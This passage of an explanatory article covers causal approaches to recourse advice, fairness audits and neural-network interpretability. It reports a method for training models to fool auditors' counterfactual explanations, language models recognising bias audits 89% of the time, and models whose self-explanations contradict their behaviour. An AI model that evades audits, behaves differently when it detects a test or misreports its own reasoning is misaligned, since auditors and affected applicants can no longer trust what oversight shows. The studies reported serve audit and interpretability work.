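The score reaches 100 when $\Delta = 12.5$, which gives the applicant an income of 52.5 and savings of 23.75. The input-only calculation gave a raise of 20 because it left savings unchanged when income rose.

Ignoring causes can also make advice too optimistic. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) describes a lender that requires income to exceed spending by at least 1. An applicant with an income of 1 and spending of 0.5 seems to need only 0.5 more income. But if they spend half of any extra income, they need 1 more, and if they spend all of it, no raise will be enough.

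Karimi and colleagues prove that acting on an input-only explanation generally produces the predicted result only if the features the person changes don't affect other features. In the loan example, savings don't influence income, so saving 10 more would work as predicted. Whether that is easier than earning 12.5 more depends on the applicant, and any automated method has to rely on guesses about how difficult each action is.

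They also compared the two approaches on a German credit dataset. One rejected applicant was a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow $1,938 over 24 months. The input-only advice amounted to waiting six years. The causal advice was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period. Among 50 rejected applicants, following the input-only advice took on average 39% more effort than following the causal advice when the decision model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree.

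These figures depend on causal equations that Karimi and colleagues assumed were linear and estimated from the data. If the equations are right, the causal method can't do worse than the input-only method, because the actions it considers include the input-only ones. The experiment therefore shows how much effort causal advice would save if the model were correct, but it didn't test this with people who followed the advice and applied again.

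### When the equations are unknown

The three steps need the equation for savings, and even perfect experiments may not reveal it. Suppose $U$ is spread evenly between 0 and 8 among applicants, so ours is one of the best savers at their income. The equation above implies that they would still be one of the best savers after a raise. Now suppose instead that the order reverses once income passes 45, so that

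$$\text{savings} = 0.3 \times \text{income} + (8 - U)$$

Since $8 - U$ is also spread evenly between 0 and 8, both versions predict the same range of savings at every income, and we could not tell them apart with a randomised experiment. The same was true of the two possible worlds behind the drug trial described earlier. But under the second version, a raise of 12.5 would leave our applicant with savings of 15.75 and a score of only 84. They would need a raise of 22.5, even more than the input-only answer.

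The second version is odd, but *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen et al., 2020) uses a similar pair of models to prove that, whatever data we have, we generally can't guarantee the result of an action that affects other features unless we know the true equations. The first Karimi paper avoided this problem by assuming that noise is added to each equation, which rules out the reversal.

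The second paper proposes two remedies. One keeps the assumption of added noise but averages over many possible equations instead of relying on a single estimate. The other predicts the average effect of an action on people who share the features that the action doesn't affect. In the loan example, average savings at each income are 0.3 × income + 4, so the average score reaches 100 after a raise of 17.5. This holds under both versions, but half of the people who got that raise would still score below 100.

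We could also use a bound. Nobody in either version saves less than 0.3 × income, so a raise of 22.5 is enough for everyone. This advice is safe whichever version is true, but if the first is true, the raise is nearly twice what our applicant needs. Karimi and colleagues mention bounds on causal effects as a possible solution when there are hidden confounders, but leave them to future work.

They tested their remedies on simulated loan applicants with seven features, including education, income and savings. The table shows the results for a linear decision model. Cost is the size of the recommended change relative to the range of each feature.

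| Basis for the advice | Advice that worked | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| The true equations | 100% | 15.8% |
| A single linear estimate | 19% | 15.4% |
| A single flexible estimate | 41% | 15.6% |
| An average over possible equations | 100% | 18.0% |
| The average effect on similar people | 94% | 23.7% |

The single estimates did so badly partly because they looked for the smallest change that would just reach the threshold, where a small error can cause a rejection. The other two methods included a safety margin, which partly explains why they succeeded more often and recommended larger changes. With two other types of decision model, the single estimates worked 80–94% of the time. All of the methods were given the correct causal graph, and there were no hidden confounders, conditions a bank could not count on.

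### The second application

Even if the equation is right, the noise may have changed by the time someone applies again. Plečko and colleagues give the example of a student who fails an exam and retakes it two weeks later after going to office hours. The student's ability is probably the same, but their sleep and stress may be different. In the loan example, the applicant's $U$ of 8 might include a one-off gift that they have since spent. If $U$ falls to 3, a raise of 12.5 will bring their score only to 90.

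Earlier causal methods mostly assumed that the noise either stays the same or is drawn afresh. Plečko and colleagues allow it to change partly. When only ordinary data are available, they assume a mathematical form for the relationship between a person's first and second results. When there are records of the same people before and after they acted, they can estimate the relationship's strength and test whether the assumed form fits. If it doesn't, they use another method that learns the effects directly from the records, although they prove guarantees for it only in the linear case.

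This makes the problem easier, because the second decision is the one that matters to the applicant, and a bank can record what happens when people earn more and reapply. Those records could still be misleading, since people who choose to reapply may differ from those who don't.

### When the bank uses a different model

Advice can also fail because the bank replaces its model or could just as well have chosen another. *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* (2020) showed that advice based on one model may not work for another that is equally good, as Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) recount in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*.

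Suppose that, because income and savings are related, twice the applicant's income predicts repayment about as well as the original score, and so does four times their savings. Our applicant scores 80 on all three. Saving 10 more would be enough under the original model but would not change the income-only score. A raise of 12.5 would be enough under the original and income-only models, but would bring the savings-only score to just 95. A raise of 16.7 would be enough under all three.

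Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, searches for this kind of robust advice. For a set $H$ of competing models, the method solves

$$\min_{x'}\,\max_{h \in H}\;\ell\big(h(x'), 1\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(x, x') \le \delta$$

The loss $\ell$ is smaller when model $h$ is more favourable to the applicant, $c$ measures how hard the change is for the applicant, and $\delta$ is the largest value of $c$ the applicant can manage. The algorithm finds the best advice for a weighted mixture of the models, gives more weight to the models with the highest loss, and repeats. It can combine different types of model, such as neural networks and decision trees.

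In tests on one synthetic and five real datasets, the advice often satisfied all the competing models. Allowing larger changes generally helped, but the success rate could fall substantially when the models were more diverse. Sometimes no allowed change will satisfy them all. Jabbari measures the size of a change as the distance between the old and new features, without modelling how one feature affects another. The method therefore protects against uncertainty about the bank's model but not about the effects of the applicant's actions.

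Retraining creates a similar problem. If the bank raises its threshold to 105 while our applicant is looking for a better-paid job, a raise of 12.5 is no longer enough. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) examines how advice can stop working over time. ROAR, an earlier method that Jabbari describes, looks for advice that would still work if the model's parameters changed by a limited amount. It can't protect against larger changes, and advice that works under a wider range of changes generally requires more of the applicant.

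The advice can also lead the bank to retrain its model. If people respond by gaming the score, like the applicants in the earlier example who obtain qualifications that don't help them repay, the bank will give the affected features less weight, and those who followed the old advice may be refused. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and Jabbari, 2026) models this cycle and finds that advice that ignores causal structure can encourage a lot of gaming. In its experiments on credit data, accounting for causal effects reduced the incentive to manipulate features that don't influence repayment. It also makes the optimisation harder, because a search may stop at a suboptimal solution.

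### Manipulated explanations

So far we have assumed that the bank is honest, but Slack and colleagues show how a dishonest one could use explanations to hide unequal treatment. They consider an auditor who checks whether two groups need to make equally large changes to get a favourable decision. The bank trains a neural network so that the auditor's method finds changes of similar size for both groups. It also trains the network so that the method finds much smaller changes for the favoured group if someone first adds a small, fixed adjustment to that group's data. In one example, the adjustment includes changing a male loan applicant's age by half a year.

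The trick exploits the way many explanation methods search. They start from the person's data and improve the answer in small steps until no small step helps, so they can stop at a distant solution and miss a closer one. The bank trains its network so that searches from the real data stop at a distant solution, while searches from the adjusted data find a closer one.

In one experiment, a network predicted whether communities had violent crime, with low risk as the favourable prediction. With Wachter and colleagues' method, the average distance between a community's original data and its counterfactual was 35.7 for majority-black communities and 35.3 for the others, so the network would have looked fair. After the adjustment, the distance for the others fell to 1.8, a twentyfold reduction. The network's accuracy was 80.9%, compared with 81.2% for one trained normally. Three other explanation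 methods were also vulnerable, with the distance falling by factors of 2.3 to 4.5.

Starting each search from a randomly altered version of the data was the most effective change to the search's starting point. It cut the advantage from about 20 times to 1.2 times, but accuracy fell to 75%. Smaller networks and searches over fewer features also helped. The attack assumes the bank knows which explanation method the auditor will use. Slack and colleagues consider this realistic because regulators often publish their tests.

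A causal model would not necessarily prevent the manipulation, because the weakness is in the search, and the probabilistic methods of Karimi and colleagues also search in small steps when the decision model allows it. Slack and colleagues did not attack those methods, but they call for explanation methods that are guaranteed to find the best solution, which would remove the weakness this attack relies on.

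### Do the explanations help people?

Researchers have tested these methods on people much less often than on data. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) cites a 2021 review in which about 21% of 100 studies of counterfactual explanations included human evaluations.

Two recent studies are discouraging. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants made loan decisions with help from an AI system. Those who received counterfactual explanations understood the AI's information less well than those in the plain AI condition (p = 0.039). They also understood the explanations less well than participants given explanations based on each feature's importance (p = 0.015). However, six participants called the counterfactual explanations helpful and easy to read, while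 twelve said similar things about rule-based explanations.

In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), participants estimated both the true price of a house and the AI's prediction, and later chose whether to rely on the AI or on themselves. The study compared feature importance scores, counterfactuals with a single alternative value, counterfactuals with a range of values, and no explanation. It did not confirm the benefits that earlier research had found for single-value counterfactuals.

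Participants in both studies were using an AI system to judge something else. A rejected applicant has a different need and may care little about understanding the system if the advice gets them a loan. Neither study ran the most relevant test, which would follow applicants who received input-only advice, causal advice or none, and compare how many succeeded and how much money and effort they spent.

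### Language models explaining their own answers

We can ask a language model what would have changed its answer. Suppose it recommends rejecting a loan application, and its explanation is that it would have recommended approval if the applicant's income had been 60. We can check this by changing the income to 60 and resubmitting the application. We don't need a causal model of the applicant, because the claim is only about how the language model responds to its input.

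*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested whether several families of language models could explain their own answers with counterfactuals. The models sometimes had difficulty producing a counterfactual at all, and when they produced one, their answer to the altered input often contradicted their explanation.

Some of those contradictions could be due to chance, because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random and may give different answers to the same input. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) points out that the test is sound only for models that always give the same response to the same input, and offers a way to extend it to other models. A simpler precaution is to submit both versions of the application several times and compare how often the model approves each.

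An explanation can also pass the test without being useful. The explanation that the model would have approved an income of 500 is probably correct, but it tells the applicant almost nothing about where the threshold is. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found a trade-off between proposing changes that flip the answer and proposing small ones. By default, the models tended to suggest changes that flipped the answer trivially. To do better, a model would have to predict its own response to each altered input. The models did not do this unprompted, and instructing them to did not significantly improve the results.

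*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) also tests whether the model changes the same words that human annotators marked as relevant. This is different from accuracy, because if a model rejects an applicant for their postcode, an accurate explanation would change the postcode even if every annotator had marked the income. The study covers ten models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, which date from 2024, so newer models may behave differently. With any model, a bank can find a more reliable explanation by trying different inputs and recording the outputs than by asking the model to explain itself.

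## Auditing decisions for discrimination with causal models

An applicant learns little from an explanation of one decision about whether the system treats different groups fairly. Auditors looking for discrimination usually start with a gap between groups, such as a university admitting a larger share of male applicants than of female applicants. A causal audit works out how much of that gap comes from each route that connects sex with the decision. The same method applies to other protected attributes, which are characteristics, such as race, that the law restricts as grounds for decisions.

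### Splitting a gap into three parts

Suppose a university has two departments. The first admits 60% of its applicants and the second admits 20%, and both admit men and women at the same rate. If 80% of men and 20% of women apply to the first department, the overall admission rates are

$$\text{men: } 0.8 \times 60\% + 0.2 \times 20\% = 52\%$$

$$\text{women: } 0.2 \times 60\% + 0.8 \times 20\% = 28\%$$

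*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) describes a similar case, the well-known dispute over graduate admissions at Berkeley. The university rejected women more often than men because women applied more often to departments with low admission rates.

In the causal graph, one path from sex to admission runs through the choice of department. There may also be a direct arrow, which would mean that a department judges the same application differently depending on the applicant's sex. To separate the two, imagine women who apply wherever they would have applied as men, but whom the departments still treat as women. Let $Y_{w,D_m}$ be the result for such an applicant. Let $Y_w$ and $Y_m$ be the results if the same person were a woman or a man in every respect. The gap then splits into three parts:

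$$\begin{aligned} P(Y \mid w) - P(Y \mid m) = {} & \big[P(Y_w \mid w) - P(Y_{w,D_m} \mid w)\big] && \text{(indirect)} \\ {} + {} & \big[P(Y_{w,D_m} \mid w) - P(Y_m \mid w)\big] && \text{(direct)} \\ {} + {} & \big[P(Y_m \mid w) - P(Y_m \mid m)\big] && \text{(spurious)} \end{aligned}$$

The middle terms cancel, so the parts always add up to the gap. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) credits this kind of division to Zhang and Bareinboim. If there are no confounders in the admissions example, the indirect part is 28% − 52% = −24 percentage points and the other two parts are zero, so the whole gap runs through the choice of department.

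The spurious part is the association between sex and admission that sex does not cause. For example, the women who applied might be older on average than the men, and both departments might prefer younger applicants. Parts with opposite signs can offset each other. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) gives an example in which a direct effect lowers women's chances by one sixth while a spurious effect raises them by one sixth. An auditor who compared only the overall rates could miss the direct discrimination.

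### Counterfactual fairness

The split describes groups, but a rejected applicant may want to know whether the system treated her fairly as an individual. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a predictor $\hat{Y}$ fair to a person if its output would have had the same distribution had that person belonged to another group. For someone with protected attribute $a$ and other features $x$, this means

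$$P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a} = y \mid X = x, A = a) = P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a'} = y \mid X = x, A = a)$$

for every output $y$ and every other value $a'$ of the attribute. The calculation follows the same three steps as for the loan applicant's raise, with the attribute changed instead of income.

A woman who applied to the second department had a 20% chance of admission. As a man, she might have applied to the first. The admissions figures do not determine how likely that is, because they do not show which women would have chosen differently. If every woman who chose the first department would also have chosen it as a man, then 75% of the women in the second would have switched, and her chance of admission as a man would have been 50%. If none of the women who chose the first department would have chosen it as a man, then all the women in the second would have switched, and her chance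 would have been 60%.

The true answer lies between these limits, and any value in that range means the admissions process violates counterfactual fairness, even though neither department looks at sex. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* applies such bounds to scores that predict whether offenders will reoffend. *Fair Enough?* (2023) points out that measurements closer to the individual level are also more likely to need assumptions beyond the data.

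Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected attribute does not influence. Deleting the attribute is not enough. In their example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive than anyone else. If an insurer prices by colour alone, it overcharges that group. Suppose that preference for red is $X = A + U$, where $A$ is 1 for members of the group and 0 for others, and $U$ is aggression. The insurer can then recover $U$ as $X - A$ and price by that, but only if it knows each driver's race.

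Kusner and colleagues also tried the idea on records of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades. They believed that race and sex influenced every available score, so no feature was free of their influence. One fair model therefore inferred a hidden variable, the student's knowledge, and the other used only the part of each score that race and sex did not predict. The fair models were slightly less accurate, with errors of 0.929 and 0.918, compared with 0.873 for a model with all the features and 0.894 for one without race and sex. But the researchers checked the fairness of the ordinary models by generating counterfactual students from the causal model they had assumed, so the check could not reveal a mistake in that model.

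### Choosing which paths are unfair

Counterfactual fairness forbids every influence of the attribute, including its influence through the choice of department. Chiappa and Gillam consider that path "not unfair" in the Berkeley case. They propose a narrower standard, path-specific counterfactual fairness, under which a decision must stay the same when the attribute changes along the unfair paths only.

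The method corrects the affected features instead of discarding them. Suppose women average 64 on an entrance test and men average 70, and the whole difference comes from unequal access to coaching, which the auditor judges unfair. A woman who scored 68 did 4 points better than the average woman, so her corrected score is 74. An earlier method averages over the test scores, which would lose the information that she scored above the women's average.

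The graph does not show which paths are unfair, so an auditor has to judge that. The path through choice of department may be fair if applicants choose freely and the university only has to judge them equally once they apply. It is harder to defend if staff in the first department discouraged women from applying, or if the university gave fewer places to the subjects that women prefer. The admission rates and the 24-point gap would be the same in each case. An auditor could add discouragement to the graph as a separate variable and measure its effect, but would still have to decide how much responsibility the university bears for the choices that discouragement does not explain.

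### Wrong graphs and disputed counterfactuals

A hidden confounder can conceal direct discrimination even when each department admits men and women at equal rates. Suppose the first department admits 80% of well-prepared men and 40% of other men. If half its male applicants are well prepared, it admits 60% of male applicants overall. Suppose also that only well-prepared women apply there, and that the department admits 60% of them. The overall rates are equal, but a well-prepared woman's chance of admission is 20 percentage points lower than that of an equally prepared man. Preparation influences both the choice of department and admission, so an auditor who has no record of it will report that sex has a direct effect of zero. Chiappa and Gillam note that the direct effect is not identifiable in such cases.

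*The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (2019) offers a partial remedy. The auditor states how strong the hidden confounding might be, and an algorithm finds the largest violation of counterfactual fairness that it could cause. The auditor still has to defend the assumed strength. In the paper's tests, predictors designed to be counterfactually fair lost less of their fairness than standard ones, even under strong confounding.

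Kusner and colleagues concede that, as in the loan example, even experiments cannot establish which equations are correct, so auditors should treat the equations as provisional. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) gives the usual defence, that every idea of fairness rests on assumptions about how unfairness arises, and that a causal model exposes those assumptions to criticism. This is a good reason to publish the graph but a weaker reason to trust the number calculated from it, particularly if the company under audit chose the graph's causal links.

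A deeper objection is that the counterfactual may have no clear meaning. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, 2022) cites a 2018 law review article in which Issa Kohler-Hausmann warned of the dangers of counterfactual thinking about racial discrimination. A doctor can give or withhold a drug, but nobody can change a person's race and leave the rest of their life as it was. Someone of another race might have had different parents, grown up in a different town and been treated differently at school. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that an auditor must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and what makes one close to the actual world. Two auditors could choose differently without either making a factual mistake.

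Kusner and colleagues reply that "race" is shorthand for many more specific things, some of which people can change. An employer can alter the perception of race, for example, by removing names from applications. This reply works well for direct discrimination, which depends on the perception of race. It helps less with indirect effects, because removing a name from an application does not change which schools the applicant attended.

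### Experiments on the system itself

An auditor with access to the system can intervene on perceived race or sex without drawing a causal graph of society. The method comes from labour economics, where researchers sent employers fictitious applications that differed only in the name. An auditor can submit the same CV to a language model thousands of times, changing only the name. Because the auditor sets the name, no confounder can link it to the rest of the CV.

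In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked fourteen language models whether to invite candidates to a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of identical profiles, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively White name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points in favour of White names. A field experiment at 108 large American companies had found a gap of 1.6 points. None of the thirteen newer models significantly favoured White names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results would not be significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Because GPT-3.5-turbo was the only older model tested, the evidence for a change across generations depends on its results alone.

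The way an auditor asks a question can affect the result as much as the names in it. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The requests asked for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four candidates in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, the racial gap was 0.2 percentage points, within the margin of error. Black names received hiring ratings 0.05 points higher on a five-point scale, but this difference was also not significant after correction.

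Being first on the list improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions, which was at least comparable to any demographic effect on ranking. The models also recognised obvious audits. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed a model four identical applications under different names and later asked what the request was for, it described the request as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The models ranked identical applications as ties in every case, whether the candidates differed in race or only in a hobby, so this format revealed nothing about preferences. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore hid the comparison among applications of varying quality, and the share of such answers fell to 2%.

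They tested whether their method could detect bias by planting disparities in the data. It recovered large ones well and small ones unreliably. For hiring, but not for lending or triage, they could rule out a ranking penalty as large as one that an earlier study had reported for charitable aid. They also nearly made a mistake that causal modelling is meant to prevent. In one part of the experiment, rewording the instructions seemed to reverse the racial difference, by a raw figure of 0.32, but the Black and White names had appeared on different applications. When they compared the same applications, the figure fell to 0.01.

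These experiments need far fewer assumptions than a causal model of society, but they answer a narrower question. Swapping the sex on each application would reveal no discrimination at the imaginary university, because the 24-point gap arises before anyone reads an application. Names suggest social class as well as race, and dialect can also signal race. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone. It also cites name-swapping studies that found disadvantages for women and racial minorities, so the null result may not hold for other models and tasks.

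A company may also use a language model only to summarise CVs for a later decision. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly a million such summaries by four models. When the candidate's name changed, the facts stayed largely the same but the evaluative language varied, mostly in extreme cases. In a simulated hiring process, this made decisions less stable without consistently favouring one group. An audit that compares only average outcomes could miss the problem, but auditors can look for it by swapping names and comparing each pair of results.

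### Is causality necessary to balance several aims?

Fairness is only one of the properties people want from an AI system, and improving it can make another worse. Binkyte, Sheth, Schölkopf and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, that causality is "necessary to understand and balance" such trade-offs.

Fairness, privacy, robustness and explainability can each be described as a requirement that something stay the same when something else changes. For fairness, the output should stay the same when a protected attribute changes. For privacy, it should barely change if one person's records are removed from the training data. For robustness, performance should hold up in a new environment. An explainable system should respond predictably to relevant changes and not to irrelevant ones. Training for accuracy rewards a model for using any correlation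 that helps it predict the training data, including correlations that violate these requirements.

Binkyte and colleagues accept that statistical methods may be enough for a single aim. They argue that when there are several aims, someone must decide which correlations to keep, and observational data are not in general enough to determine which correlations reflect stable mechanisms. They also accept that a causal model cannot remove every conflict, since stronger privacy often makes a system less useful and some disputes about fairness concern values.

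Binkyte and colleagues illustrate the argument with 6,000 simulated patients from three hospitals. The task is to predict which of them will return to hospital within 30 days. Age influences readmission through a laboratory measurement, through the type of insurance, and directly. They count the first path as legitimate and the other two as unfair. Each hospital also has its own policy, which affects readmission, and leaves an artifact in the data that has no effect on readmission.

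The experiment compared five methods over five random runs. One used all the inputs without any correction, one added noise to every input for privacy, and one penalised differences in predictions between age groups. The explicit causal method used the graph to select two inputs, the laboratory measurement and the hospital. The fifth, called implicitly causal, was trained without the full graph, on varied simulated hospitals and on patients with altered insurance. The explicit causal method scored best on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability, and the implicit one scored best on robustness.

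Most of these wins follow from the design. The fairness score measures how much a prediction changes when the insurance type changes, so a model that does not use insurance must score perfectly. The privacy score measures how well an attacker can infer a patient's insurance from the laboratory measurement and the prediction. The causal model's prediction adds only information about the hospital, which is unrelated to insurance in the simulation. Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge that the explainability score is perfect by construction, because it measures reliance on the two inputs the causal model uses.

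The accuracy result is more surprising, because insurance influences readmission in the simulation and discarding it should reduce accuracy. The likely reason is that only the causal model received the hospital's identity as an input, while the others had to infer it from the noisy artifact. Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge this difference and reply that the graph identifies the hospital as a legitimate input. But an analyst without a graph might well include the hospital too, and the experiment does not test how the other methods would perform with it.

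The simulation shows that a correct causal graph can reveal when one change serves several aims, as dropping insurance did for fairness and privacy. It cannot show that causal knowledge is necessary for meeting several aims at once, because the two corrective methods in the comparison each targeted only one. Establishing that would require showing that methods without causal knowledge fail even when designed for all the aims together. Binkyte and colleagues call the simulation a proof of concept and note that they tried only one graph with one set of coefficients.

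A manager might also choose the same inputs without a graph, by telling an analyst to use medical measurements and the hospital but not age or insurance. A defender could reply that this instruction already relies on causal knowledge. Binkyte and colleagues' idea of implicit causality is broader still, and includes varied training data and other techniques that encourage stable behaviour. Such a broad definition makes the claim of necessity more plausible, but the claim then no longer implies that anyone has to build a causal model.

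### What the law requires

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that organisations base on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those used in employment, education and access to essential services. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

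In July 2026, the EU postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. According to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which now apply to these uses from 2 December 2027. The right in Article 86 falls under Chapter IX, so it took effect on 2 August 2026, when the Act began to apply generally. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so it is unclear how far people can rely on the right before December 2027.

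Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* explains that Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers only decisions made solely by automated means, while Article 86 also applies when a human takes part. The GDPR entitles people subject to solely automated decisions to meaningful information about the logic involved. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a 2025 case about a refused mobile phone contract, the EU's Court of Justice suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. An organisation can work that out by changing the inputs to its system, without a causal model of the person's life.

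No regulator or court appears to require a causal model for explanations or discrimination audits. The amended AI Act allows companies to process sensitive data such as race where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, which could make causal audits easier. But FPF notes that the new provision for systems outside the high-risk category creates no duty to look for bias.

New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, but these audits measure the ratio between groups' selection rates. At the imaginary university, that ratio would be 28 to 52, or 54%, whether the gap came from biased departments or from applicants' choices.

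## Explaining a neural network by intervening on its internals

The name-swapping audits changed a system's input and recorded its output. Researchers with full access to a neural network can also intervene on the calculations between input and output. Each unit, or neuron, combines numbers from earlier neurons using fixed weights and passes on the result, called its activation. A trained network is therefore a structural causal model whose equations are all known.

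In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) describe networks as closed and controlled systems. There can be no hidden confounders, because only the input and the weights enter the calculation. We can read and reset any activation, so finding an exact counterfactual for a single case takes about as much computation as running the network again. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out that the only limit on such experiments is how much computation they need.

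A language model has billions of weights. A list of all its multiplications would be a complete causal account of its behaviour, but nobody could learn anything from reading it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability therefore look for simpler algorithms that describe what a network does.

One approach is to train a small model, called a probe, to predict some quantity from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the quantity, but we have to intervene on the activations to find out whether the network uses it. Geiger, Lu and colleagues construct a simple network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output.

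### Activation patching

Activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, replaces some of a network's activations on one input with its activations on another. Geiger, Lu and colleagues illustrate it with a network that adds three numbers. A person might add the first two numbers and then the third, and we want to know whether the network does the same.

Suppose we suspect that a group of neurons holds the first sum. We run the network on (4, 5, 6) and record the group's activations. Then we run it on (1, 2, 3), but replace the group's activations with the recorded ones. If the group holds the first sum, the network now adds 9 and 3, so it outputs 12 instead of 6.

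A single result of 12 is not proof, because a group that held the sum of the last two numbers would also give 12. The totals match because each number in (4, 5, 6) is three higher than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3). Taking the activations from (4, 5, 9) instead would distinguish the two cases.

| What the group holds | Output after patching from (4, 5, 6) | Output after patching from (4, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
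| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |
| The first number | 9 | 9 |
| The sum of the first two | 12 | 12 |
| The sum of the last two | 12 | 15 |
| The sum of all three | 15 | 18 |

The prediction has to hold for every pair of inputs. If the numbers are single digits, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs, and a computer can check them all. For a language model, researchers can test only a sample.

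### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction makes this kind of test precise. Let $C$ be the algorithm, $S$ its variable for the first sum, $N$ the network and $L$ the group of neurons. The test is whether

$$C^{S \leftarrow a'}(a) = N^{L \leftarrow a'}(a)$$

for all inputs $a$ and $a'$. The left side is the algorithm's output on $a$ when $S$ has the value it would have had on $a'$, and the right side is the network's output after the corresponding patch. If another group of neurons passes the same test for the third number, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

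In general, each variable in the algorithm must correspond to its own part of the network, and intervening on that part must have the same effect as intervening on the variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that this correspondence matters because two models can agree under interventions even when we don't know where in the network each variable is. In practice the match is rarely perfect, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of patches after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts.

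Geiger, Lu and colleagues applied the method to networks that judged whether one sentence implied or contradicted another. Their algorithm compared matching phrases in the two sentences and then combined the results. A network based on the language model BERT scored 88% on a difficult test, and patching showed that it partly followed the algorithm's structure. A simpler network scored 46% and showed no such structure.

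A network may also spread one quantity over many neurons, each of which contributes to other quantities too. Several of the same researchers later developed distributed alignment search, which patches directions, meaning weighted combinations of neurons. If $h$ and $h'$ are the activations on the two inputs and the rows of $Q$ are perpendicular directions of length one, the patched activations are

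$$(I - Q^\top Q)\,h + Q^\top Q\,h'$$

The first term keeps everything about the original input except its values along the chosen directions, and the second term supplies those values from the other input. A computer adjusts $Q$ until the patched outputs match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. This makes the search practical in large networks, but it also means that $Q$ is chosen only by how well it does on the test.

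### Many explanations for one network

If several different explanations pass, it is unclear what we learn from any one of them. Méloux, Portet and colleagues looked for such cases in networks small enough to search thoroughly in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. An algorithm could compute this by checking that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or by checking whether each input is true without the other.

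They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that give the right answers on their own, and found 85. The neurons in each circuit could be read as logic gates in an average of 536 ways, which makes about 45,500 explanations. They then took two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that matched the algorithms' variables under patching. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Most of these explanations contradict one another, either about the algorithm or about where it is in the network.

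The problem became worse in larger networks. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. The median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Training one network to compute several logic gates reduced these numbers, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

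This is a problem of identifiability, like recovering hidden variables from images, except that here we already know every equation. XOR is an extreme case because its only four inputs rule out few explanations. A language model's behaviour on millions of sentences would rule out many more, but the model also has far more parts that could match an explanation. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are very different from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

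They also consider the reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe the world differently but make the same predictions. An engineer who wants to predict or change a network's behaviour may be satisfied with any explanation that allows this. The reply is less helpful to an auditor who wants to know whether a lending system infers applicants' race when making decisions. If one valid explanation contains a variable for race and another doesn't, the auditor still has no answer.

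### When the mapping does the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the mapping between network and algorithm can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs the task. The result holds under fairly weak conditions, mainly that different inputs always produce different activations and that every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output.

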